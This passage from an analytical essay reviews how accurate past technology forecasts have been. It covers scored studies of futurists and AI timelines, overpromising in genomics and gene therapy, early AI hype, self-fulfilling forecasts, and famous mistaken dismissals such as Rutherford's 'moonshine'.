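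Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study it had commissioned. One reason is that the study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. For example, a 1972 forecast predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. That delay is well within the eight years that the 30% rule allows, so the forecast would pass, even though it overstated the rise since 1972 by about a quarter.

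Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported by far the best forecasting record. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer, and had ten senior Army scientists grade them for accuracy from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about physical things like guns and armour.

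Their standard was lenient about timing and adoption. A technology passed if, by 2020, any advanced country had a tested system, was selling one or was trying one out, even if it had arrived fifteen years early or hardly any army had bought it. The same 81 forecasts score higher under looser definitions, with 81% at least half right and 89% pointing to a line of research that still seemed promising. Kott and Perconti (2025) restated the result as "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, written for the NATO Defense College.

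The way they prepared the list also limits what it can show. They dropped vague forecasts and deleted caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", so the scores can't be used to judge whether the original writers were overconfident. The list also contains opposing forecasts, for instance that electromagnetic guns would operate on an aerial gunship and that such guns would not be available on ground or air platforms. At least one of these had to be wrong, so a perfect score was impossible. Kott and Perconti consider it more serious that they did not count the important technologies nobody had predicted, which could surprise an army even if every forecast on its list came true.

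### Famous futurists and their judges

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who repeated the claim, counted 115 of 147 as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", or off by a year or two. Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

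Luu took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking winners or losers himself. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Most predictions by others, such as Alvin Toffler, were too vague to score. Luu thinks the poor performers applied one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to subjects they knew superficially, and rarely examined their past mistakes. He contrasts them with people who knew one field deeply, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%. This explanation is plausible, but Luu's data can't establish it. He picked the second group from memory because they had decent records, and he acknowledges that this may bias the comparison.

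Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, judges both Kurzweil and futurists generally more favorably, placing Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They had become famous for their stories, so choosing them did not favor people known for lucky forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and none of their fiction, and graded each prediction for accuracy and difficulty. On predictions for thirty or more years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Several of Asimov's correct predictions were far from obvious, but some of Heinlein's were easy, such as his prediction that nobody would have invented time travel.

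A later experiment gives some idea of how much such scores depend on the judge. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one Asimov article, using nearly the same rules as Arb. The model and the human readers gave the same grade to seven of ten predictions that both had found. Ten is a small sample, but with this much room for judgement, a gap of ten percentage points between two futurists probably means little. The gap between Kurzweil's scores of 7% and 86% is too large to explain that way unless the judges had very different ideas of what he had predicted or what would fulfil it.

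### Dated predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of predictions that had already failed.

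The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model. As a result Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of person:

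| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although the numbers in each are small. The table can't show whether people who work on general intelligence expect it soon because they know more, or whether they chose the work because they already expected it soon.

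The pattern of "always about twenty years away" survived the correction, and it is good evidence that many forecasters had no firm basis for their dates. People often cite it as proof that such predictions are worthless, but it does not measure accuracy as Albright's study does. In 2012, only predictions whose dates had passed could be checked, and all of those had failed. A prediction made in 2012 of human-level AI in 15 to 25 years falls due between 2027 and 2037. If people keep predicting that an event is twenty years away, they will be wrong until about twenty years before it happens, when the same prediction will be correct.

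### The thin record in biology and medicine

Albright's list is the best source on these fields. It had one group of forecasts on health and another on biotechnology and agriculture, and Albright reports that the panel judged neither more than half right. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts out of the whole 100 concerned human hibernation. Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain it from their data. (The steadier trends in computing are the usual explanation.)

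Mullins had no separate category for medicine. All seven forecasts checked from a single 1983 report on the future of agriculture came true. Kott and Perconti left out biological warfare, and Armstrong and Sotala's predicted dates are all for AI.

The most direct evidence is a small exercise on mental health care that Kott and Perconti describe. In 1981 its participants predicted that nine developments would occur within thirty years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the participants probably had some foresight, but 18 predictions are too few to determine how much.

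Luu also scored a medical forecast. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year annually. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. By Luu's figures, the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries reducing early deaths, which is weak evidence of how far the longest lives can be extended. Kurzweil later moved the date to 2029. He had started from a figure that was too high and assumed that the gains would accelerate, even though a plot of life expectancy since 1950 would have shown steady or slowing growth.

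### Can anyone learn from this record?

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed these studies for Open Philanthropy, concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no level of accuracy specified. Others are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so when half their forecasts were correct, we can't tell whether they were sensibly unsure or overconfident. Most of the exercises also lack a baseline, and he was not convinced that the random-guess figures in the Fye and Mullins studies could serve as one. Most of the forecasters had little reason to try hard, since as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the forecasts.

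Karnofsky accepts that there is no benchmark for a good score, but he thinks people can still read the predictions, judge how difficult they were and form an opinion. He thinks the writers' record looks "fine", or at least not hopeless. The writers made their predictions casually, he adds, whereas recent forecasts of AI draw on surveys, models and explicit counterarguments. He guesses that people should take the recent forecasts a lot more seriously. That is reasonable but untested, and more work does not always produce better forecasts. Karnofsky has also argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, a thesis that would be weaker if long-range forecasting were hopeless.

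Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. Karnofsky needs to show only that thoughtful people sometimes foresee surprising things decades ahead. A few clear, difficult hits are enough to show this, provided they did not come from a mass of random guesses. Muehlhauser wanted to know how far a funder should rely on a given long-range forecast. A hit rate without probabilities or a baseline is of little use for deciding that, whether it is 35% or 76%.

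### The argument from past failure

People often respond to a bold forecast about AI or biotechnology by pointing out that such forecasts usually fail. Karnofsky was answering a careful version from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future if one does not select those who are famous for being right. In its blunter everyday form the argument runs:

1. Most past forecasts of great technological change were wrong.
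2. This forecast is of the same kind.
3. Therefore it is probably wrong.
4. People can safely ignore a forecast that is probably wrong.

Most people's evidence for the first premise is the failed forecasts they remember, which are a selected sample. A confident promise of thinking machines within a decade makes a better story than a cautious estimate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimists are more likely to enter a field and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They outnumbered the famous optimists of the period, but few people quote them. Selection can also make forecasters look more accurate than they were, as when admirers share Asimov's best guesses. Still, the complete lists give the premise some support. About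 55% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts failed, as did about 65% of those that Mullins checked.

The second premise is the weakest, because the result depends heavily on which past forecasts one compares. Four in five of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts came true. Philip Tetlock has suggested a limit of about five years for useful geopolitical forecasts, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) points out that Moore's law was a strong guide to progress in computer chips for nearly fifty years. One could compare a forecast about AI with the computing forecasts, which have a good record, or with predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which have a bad one. One could also compare it with the forecasts of AI progress that people have scored since 2022, most of which underestimated that progress. Anyone who uses the argument has to defend their choice of comparison.

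Large changes may still come even if a forecast of them is probably wrong. Someone who rejects the claim that AI will transform medicine by 2040 may expect it to happen in 2050, in 2090 or never, and the failure of past forecasts is not evidence for "never" over a later date. The claim that little will change is also a forecast and should be tested in the same way. Armstrong and Sotala give an example of such a forecast, quoting a Boeing engineer who supposedly said of a plane for ten passengers that nobody would ever build a bigger one.

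The evidence only partly supports the view that expecting little change is usually the safer bet. In Luu's scores, the economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. But Caplan could choose which claims to bet against, so his record mainly shows that he is good at spotting weak ones. A sceptic who had to answer every question would have found it harder. Someone who predicted in 1967 that none of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations would arrive by 2000 would have been right about 55 times, against 45 for Kahn and Wiener, but wrong four times out of five in computing.

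A forecast that is probably wrong can still be worth preparing for if being unprepared would be much worse than preparing unnecessarily. Suppose forecasters who have been right a third of the time tell a health ministry that a cheap cure for sickle cell disease will arrive within ten years. The ministry would be foolish to close its existing clinics, but it could sensibly spend a little on planning how to deliver the cure.

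## Forecasts that promised too much

A forecast is inflated if it promised more, or sooner, than the evidence at the time justified. A false forecast is not necessarily inflated, because some events that a well-calibrated forecaster considers likely will still not happen.

People inflate forecasts for different reasons. Some believe a new method will work and give too little weight to what nobody yet knows. Others know the work well but make a planning error, leaving out delays or whole stages, as homeowners do when they guess how long a new kitchen will take. Promoters choose a claim for its effect on voters, investors or patients, whether or not they believe it. These reasons are hard to separate, because people seldom record their motives and one speech can mix all three. Trying is still useful, because comparison with similar past projects can correct a planning error, while a promoter's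 claim may be poor evidence even of what the promoter expects.

### The medical promises of the Human Genome Project

In June 2000 scientists completed a rough draft of the human genome. In *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome*, US President Bill Clinton (2000) said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". He expected doctors to become increasingly able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "in coming years", and thought it conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. WORLD's *Humbled science* quotes Craig Venter, whose company had produced a rival draft, as seeing at least the potential to bring cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes", which, like Clinton's "in coming years", gives no date that anyone could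 check.

Francis Collins, the geneticist who led the public project, was more definite. In a 1999 lecture he described a 23-year-old smoker in 2010 whose genetic tests show raised risks of heart disease, colon cancer and lung cancer. This was a scenario, but listeners could easily take it for a forecast. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian wrote around 2001 that predictive tests for many common conditions were likely by 2010. By 2020 they expected gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness, and probably a molecular profile of every tumour to guide its treatment. According to *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, Collins had also suggested in 2000 that therapeutic medicine might see a "complete transformation" in another 15 or 20 years.

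Ten years after the White House event, Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, returned to a slide listing his six predictions for 2010 and judged, with caveats, that all had come true. They included predictive tests for a dozen conditions, a US ban on genetic discrimination and continuing inequality of access. A dozen conditions was a less ambitious target than the article's "many common conditions". Collins also conceded that the consequences for clinical medicine had been "modest" and that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010) reported his view that many early predictions had been prematurely hyped. HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10* reported that he now expected most of the revolution in the next 10 to 20 years, which moved his window from 2015–2020 to 2020–2030.

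In *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, Sturdy (2025) traces the scientific cause of the delay, mainly through British research. Geneticists expected a fairly small number of common DNA variants to explain much of the inherited risk of common diseases. They searched for these variants by comparing the genomes of people with and without a disease. In 2007 a consortium of more than 50 British research groups reported 24 places in the genome strongly linked to one or another of seven diseases. The method worked, but each variant raised the risk so little that even a combination of them was of limited use for prediction. Researchers then looked for rarer variants with larger effects, but in 2015 another large British study reported no evidence of them.

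The forecasters had reason to be cautious from the start. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian expected that five to ten genes, perhaps more, would each raise the risk of diabetes slightly. If a gene raises the risk only slightly, a patient learns little from a test for it. Geneticists have since linked hundreds of places in the genome to type 2 diabetes. The optimism seems to have been honest, but it went beyond what the forecasters' own writing about the biology supported.

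Two forecasts that Collins made together in 2010 show that the biology was harder to predict than the cost of sequencing. He expected the cost of sequencing a genome to fall below $1,000 within three to five years, and the sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. He also expected much of the missing inherited risk to turn up as the technology advanced, partly in rare variants with larger effects, but the 2015 study did not find those variants. He could base the cost forecast on a roughly 14,000-fold fall over ten years, but he had only a hypothesis about where the missing risk would be found.

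In 2021 the trade magazine GEN asked specialists to check Collins's older predictions. Around 2000 he had not expected the $1,000 genome until 2030, which was far too cautious. Oncologists did use molecular markers to choose treatments, much as he had predicted for 2020. But few American hospitals tested patients' genes before prescribing drugs, and many doctors were not comfortable interpreting genetic results.

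The largest gains came in rare diseases, which had attracted less attention in 2000. Sequencing now identifies the responsible gene in about half of cases, according to a Spanish sequencing centre's director in Ara's *The human genome, 25 years later* (2026). But a diagnosis often doesn't lead to treatment, and Sturdy finds that outcomes have improved only for a few rare diseases and some cancers. At a 25th-anniversary event in Madrid, Roderic Guigó, who worked on the genome project, said that its impact had been important but not as extraordinary as promised. He acknowledged that scientists had underestimated how hard the genome's instructions are to interpret.

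### Gene therapy, from 1990 to 2025

Gene therapy treats disease by giving a patient's cells a working gene, or by switching off or repairing a faulty one. In September 1990 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began the first approved trial. They took white blood cells from Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old with an inherited immune deficiency, used a virus to add the gene she lacked, and returned the cells to her blood. Her health improved, but she was also taking a drug that replaced the missing enzyme, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped.

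Hundreds of trials followed without a clear cure. In 1995 an expert panel told the NIH that researchers and their sponsors had oversold their results, leading the public to believe the field was more advanced than it was. This is unusually direct evidence of promotion because the scientists on the panel had reviewed the work at the funder's request.

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. His liver could not properly clear ammonia from his blood, but diet and drugs controlled his mild form of the disorder. The researchers were testing the safety of a treatment they hoped to give to babies with the severe form. They infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a corrective gene. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. Federal investigators found that the team had not properly reported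 serious side effects in earlier patients. The lead researcher also held shares in a company with a stake in the technology.

Collins, McKusick and Jegalian acknowledged that gene therapy had suffered "a series of disappointments", yet Collins forecast success for a few conditions by 2010. French doctors soon restored the immune systems of several babies, but some developed leukaemia because the virus carrying the therapeutic gene had inserted it near genes that can cause cancer. Brown (2003) recounts in *Hope Against Hype* that only months after regulators suspended such trials, the British government promised £10 million for gene therapy and suggested that licences would come within five to ten years.

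Taken literally, the British forecast of a licence came true, but it was a poor guide to whether patients would benefit. In 2012 European regulators approved Glybera, a gene therapy for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. It cost about a million euros, and only one patient received it commercially before its maker let the licence lapse in 2017.

In 2017 the US regulator approved Kymriah, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack leukaemia, and Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness. Casgevy, the CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, followed in 2023. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) cites counts of approved products for 2023 that range from 22 to more than 100, depending largely on whether they include related cell and RNA therapies.

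In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug designed for his particular mutation in about six months. His disorder belonged to the same family as Gelsinger's. The doctors delivered the editor to his liver in tiny fat particles instead of a virus. Afterwards he could eat more protein and take less medicine, but it will take years to learn how well the effect lasts.

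The idea behind gene therapy was sound, and the early forecasters' main mistake was to treat delivery as a minor detail. Getting a gene into enough of the right cells, without provoking an immune reaction or causing cancer, took most of the next 27 years. Even now, some treatments cost over $2 million, and doctors can't be sure how long the benefits will last. Hilberg and colleagues read 176 British and American newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023 and found the coverage overwhelmingly hopeful despite these problems.

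### Simon, Minsky and the Lighthill report

Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell forecast that within ten years, by 1967, a computer would be chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music of real aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. A program did prove the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but not until 1996.

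Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he disputed the quotation, so it is weak evidence for writers who use it as their main example of AI hype. The 1967 prediction is well documented, and it was wrong on any ordinary reading of "generation".

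These researchers had real results. Newell and Simon's first program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a famous work on logic. But success on small problems was a poor predictor of success on large ones, because the number of possibilities multiplies at each step. With ten options per step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten steps. Simon and Minsky seem to have been honest optimists who underestimated this difficulty, although they also led laboratories that needed money.

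In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of artificial intelligence by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised", and he especially blamed the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program had to consider as problems got larger. Some researchers had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Leading AI scientists disputed his account in a televised debate, but afterwards only a few British universities still received funding for AI research.

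Lighthill was right about the methods of his time, but his argument was a weaker guide to the distant future because later programs learned from data which possibilities they could ignore.

### How often promising findings reach patients

Famous cases are a selected sample. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, avoided this problem by starting from the promises. They searched six major journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new treatment or way of preventing disease. Then they checked what had happened by October 2002:

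| Stage reached | Findings out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for use | 5 |
| In wide use | 1 |

Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years rarely did so later. Findings with an author from industry moved into human research about eight times as fast, perhaps because companies funded the work or picked the more promising findings.

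The study shows that a reader in 1983 should have given a typical promise of this kind about a 5% chance of leading to a licence within twenty years. It had no comparison group, so it does not show whether scientists who make promises do worse than those who make none. A 5% success rate also does not mean that the research was a waste, since one widely used treatment can do enough good to justify many failures.

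Newer work gives a similar figure for the last stage. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) examined therapies first tested in animals at least ten years earlier. Half had reached a study in people and 40% a randomised trial, but only 5% had been approved. A much larger share reached trials than in the older sample. In a third study, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026), only 3 of 83 drugs for acute injuries were clear successes, meaning new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested in rodents. Companies that design drugs with AI hope to beat such rates.

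### Was there a biotech revolution?

The dispute over biotechnology as a whole is about how fast change happens. Nightingale and Martin argued in *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004) that the output of new medicines had not kept pace with research spending. They saw biotechnology spreading slowly and step by step, as earlier technologies typically had, and called many expectations "wildly optimistic". In a longer paper with the same main title, Hopkins, Martin and colleagues (2007) concluded that the evidence did not support a revolution in health care or economic development, and that governments that assumed one would misjudge the pace of change.

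Antibody drugs have since become some of the world's best-selling medicines, and messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery. So it was wrong to read the two papers as proof that biotechnology would never matter much.

But these successes mostly support the papers' claims about pace. Scientists invented the method for making uniform antibodies in 1975, regulators approved the first such drug in 1986, and an antibody first became the best-selling drug around 2012. The vaccines were quick to design because researchers had worked on messenger RNA for three decades. Whether a change that takes thirty or forty years counts as a revolution depends partly on the definition, but a government that expected the change within ten years would have planned badly.

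### Neglected steps

Suppose that for a treatment to succeed, scientists must find the gene, deliver a working copy, avoid dangerous side effects, succeed in a large trial and persuade someone to pay. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A forecaster who finds each step likely can easily feel that the whole is likely too. One who overlooks two of the steps would put the chance at 51%.

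The writer Gwern Branwen warns against the opposite mistake in *Technology Forecasting*. Critics often treat one design as the only possible one, find a weak step in it and declare the goal out of reach, even though engineers need only one route that works. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would succeed.

Three independent routes with a 33% chance each give about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. Alternatives at every step help even more. With two independent options per step, each 80% likely to work, a step fails 4% of the time and a five-step chain succeeds about 82% of the time. But routes often share a step. If every version of a treatment needs the same insurer to pay, and the insurer agrees 80% of the time, no number of laboratory methods can lift the total above 80%. Branwen accepts that multiplying the probabilities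 of the steps is valid where there is an unavoidable bottleneck.

Both arguments fit gene therapy. The early dates were wrong because forecasters neglected necessary steps. Treatments eventually came because researchers found alternative routes, using other viruses, cells treated outside the body and fat particles. Finding another route usually takes years, so the existence of alternatives is much better evidence that a treatment will eventually arrive than that it will arrive by a particular date, such as 2010.

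### How promises raise money and create more promises

People act on promises about the future. Sturdy calls a promise a commitment that attracts support and directs money. Brown, drawing on the sociologist Harro van Lente, describes how researchers can create obligations for themselves by exaggerating a little to win funders and allies. If they succeed, investors, patients and officials expect results. When problems appear, the researchers have to sound more confident to keep their supporters, until the effort becomes too great and confidence suddenly collapses.

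Brown's main example is the attempt in the 1990s to transplant pig organs into people. One member of the British regulatory body recalled believing that success was "just around the corner" once scientists had overcome the first violent immune reaction. The drug company Novartis then withdrew its funding from the leading British firm almost overnight. Patients paid too. People with Parkinson's disease told Brown and a colleague about breakthroughs that they read of once and never heard of again. (Surgeons have since 2022 transplanted organs from gene-edited pigs into a small number of patients, so this promise was at least partly premature rather than empty.)

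A field can survive disappointing results. After studies of common diseases disappointed, British ministers launched a project in 2012 to sequence 100,000 genomes. They promised benefits for cancer and rare diseases, along with new jobs and investment. Sturdy thinks the economic promises did at least as much as the medical ones to sustain funding. Funders who judge a programme only by its latest promise may never notice that it failed to keep earlier ones.

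Forecasts can promise too much even when everyone is honest. If ten equally able teams face a problem that will take 15 years, and their honest estimates range from 8 to 22 years, a funder who backs the shortest estimate will pick the team that made the largest optimistic error. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Emerging biotechnologies* (2012) identifies another honest mistake, which is judging new biotechnologies by the few earlier ones that succeeded. It also warns that excessive promising can become an accepted way for researchers to win support.

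### Forecasts that change what they predict

If promises attract money, that money will help some of them come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and forecast that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published shared roadmaps based on continued progress, so that makers of chips, machines and materials could time their investments together. A firm that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it as well. The forecast could not have done this alone, because the technology also had to be capable of improving that fast.

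A warning can lead people to prevent the harm it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later phased most of it out. NASA scientists have since estimated that, without controls, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Someone who compared the warning only with today's ozone layer might call it alarmist.

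Such effects undermine scoring, because the Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast does not influence the event. Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if everyone ignores it, and each ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt precautions that lower the chance by six points. A forecaster who publishes 80% lowers the chance to 32% and can expect a penalty of about 0.45. A forecaster who publishes 50% lowers it only to 50%, which leaves people in more danger, but can expect a smaller penalty of 0.25.

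Scoring forecasts for accuracy can reward exaggeration when the forecasts attract funding. Suppose that a technology has a 10% chance of arriving on time if the published forecast is 0%, and that each ten percentage points added to the forecast attract enough money to raise that chance by eight points. A forecast of 50% makes the chance 50%, for an expected squared-error penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 100% makes the chance 90% and reduces the expected penalty to 0.10, so the forecaster scores better by overstating the chance.

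Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating what they assume people will do. "If CFC production keeps growing, the ozone layer will thin" remains a fair claim after governments cut production. Nobody can then score it directly, but scientists can still test parts of it, for instance by measuring chlorine in the upper atmosphere. Promoters who didn't name a budget in advance can abuse the same defence by saying that their technology would have arrived if funders had paid more. A 1976 US plan for fusion power avoided this by giving dates from 1990 to 2005 for different budgets and warning that on the smallest one a working reactor might never come. Funding later fell below even that level, so the missed dates are not evidence that the planners were too optimistic.

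## Forecasts that ruled out what later happened

A dismissal is a forecast that something will not happen, or will not matter much if it does. People who dismiss a technology may think it is impossible because it would break a law of nature, as a perpetual-motion machine would. They may think only that nobody can build it with present methods. Or they may accept that someone will build it but doubt that it will matter. One new invention can refute a claim about present methods, but not a correct claim of impossibility.

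At about the time of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could carry a person long distances through the air. He allowed that a new discovery might change this. When he heard that the Wrights had flown, he replied that aeroplanes would have no practical importance because they could not carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

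### Clarke's two kinds of failure

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told this story in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which Arsov (2025) quotes at length in *Quotes*. Clarke sorted mistaken dismissals into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and they do not admit that it might exist. Clarke called Newcomb's mistake a failure of nerve because engineers had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. His example of a failure of imagination was the philosopher Auguste Comte's claim in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. A few decades later, scientists were finding out by analysing starlight.

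In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton, who had once taught the physicist Ernest Rutherford, calculated that a gram of nitroglycerine holds only a tenth of the energy needed to throw a gram clear of the Earth. He concluded that a Moon rocket was basically impossible. Anyone at the time could have found his mistake. The fuel does not have to leave the Earth, so he had shown only that a rocket needs much more fuel than cargo.

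Other cases are harder to classify, and nobody can tell in advance whether a vital fact is missing. Clarke's distinction is therefore more useful for explaining past mistakes than for avoiding new ones, although it gives forecasters a reason to check the assumptions behind a calculation.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of power from atoms were "moonshine". Writers often quote this as the classic case of an expert ruling out what was about to happen, but newspapers reported different versions of what he said.

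*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes Rutherford as speaking of people who thought they could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The London *Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that he dismissed anyone who looked for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms". *Marsh of Science* (1933), in New Zealand's Evening Star, cut the speech to a few lines and left out any limit to present methods. A 1939 biography quotes him as saying of commercially useful atomic energy that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". These may all be fragments of one speech, so it is unclear how much he meant to rule out.

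He was right about the method he was discussing. In 1932 two members of his laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. With protons of a million electronvolts each, experimenters would use about six million times as much energy as they got back. The American accelerator builder Ernest Lawrence, though unsure of success, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", but nobody has ever produced useful power that way.

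Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. He later recalled that the idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed a street. If the atoms of some element each gave off two neutrons when split by one, each split could cause two more, and a large enough lump would keep the reaction going without an accelerator. After 80 doublings, one split would have become about a trillion trillion.

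Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he did not know which element would sustain one. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that much of the patent relied on particles nobody had observed, such as neutrons bound in pairs. He thinks scientists at the time could reasonably have dismissed it. Szilard investigated beryllium and indium without success, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard cancelled his withdrawal in January, and in December 1942 he and his colleagues in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction.

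Even after the discovery of fission in Berlin, Szilard recalled, the physicist Enrico Fermi responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said he meant that it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an If Anyone Builds It piece that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, retells the exchange. The story is a good reason to ask dismissive experts for a probability, but it is not evidence of how likely an AI disaster is.

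Clarke considered Rutherford's dismissal a failure of imagination, because Rutherford had not considered that a nuclear reaction might release more energy than it took to start. This explanation fits the wording in the biography but not Rutherford's later views. In a public lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy.

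The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible new weapon. Rutherford did tell a senior British defence official around 1930 that the research might one day matter to the country's defence. But he also drew attention to neutrons in a public lecture, which he is unlikely to have done if he was trying to hide the prospect.

### Burnet on molecular biology

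The Australian scientist Macfarlane Burnet, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1960 for work on immunity, doubted that molecular and cellular biology would matter to medicine. According to Fitzpatrick's *Body politics*, Burnet's 1971 book *Genes, Dreams and Realities* expressed the view that observational and social studies would do much more than these fields to produce treatments for disease. Wikiquote's *Frank Macfarlane Burnet* attributes to him the harsher statement that he could see "no practical application of molecular biology to human affairs", but the milder comparison is a safer basis for judging him.

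Fitzpatrick, a British doctor writing in 2002, thought thirty years of disappointing results had tended to vindicate Burnet. No gene therapy had become established, and in 1996 *The Lancet* had found "very little to show for much investment" in biotechnology. He acknowledged some successes, including a hepatitis B vaccine and a drug for the anaemia that comes with kidney failure. But he left out the HIV drugs of the mid-1990s, which chemists had designed to fit the structure of a viral protein, and the breast cancer antibody Herceptin, approved in 1998. Burnet's forecast already looked weaker in 2002 than Fitzpatrick suggested, and messenger RNA vaccines and gene editing have since weakened it further.

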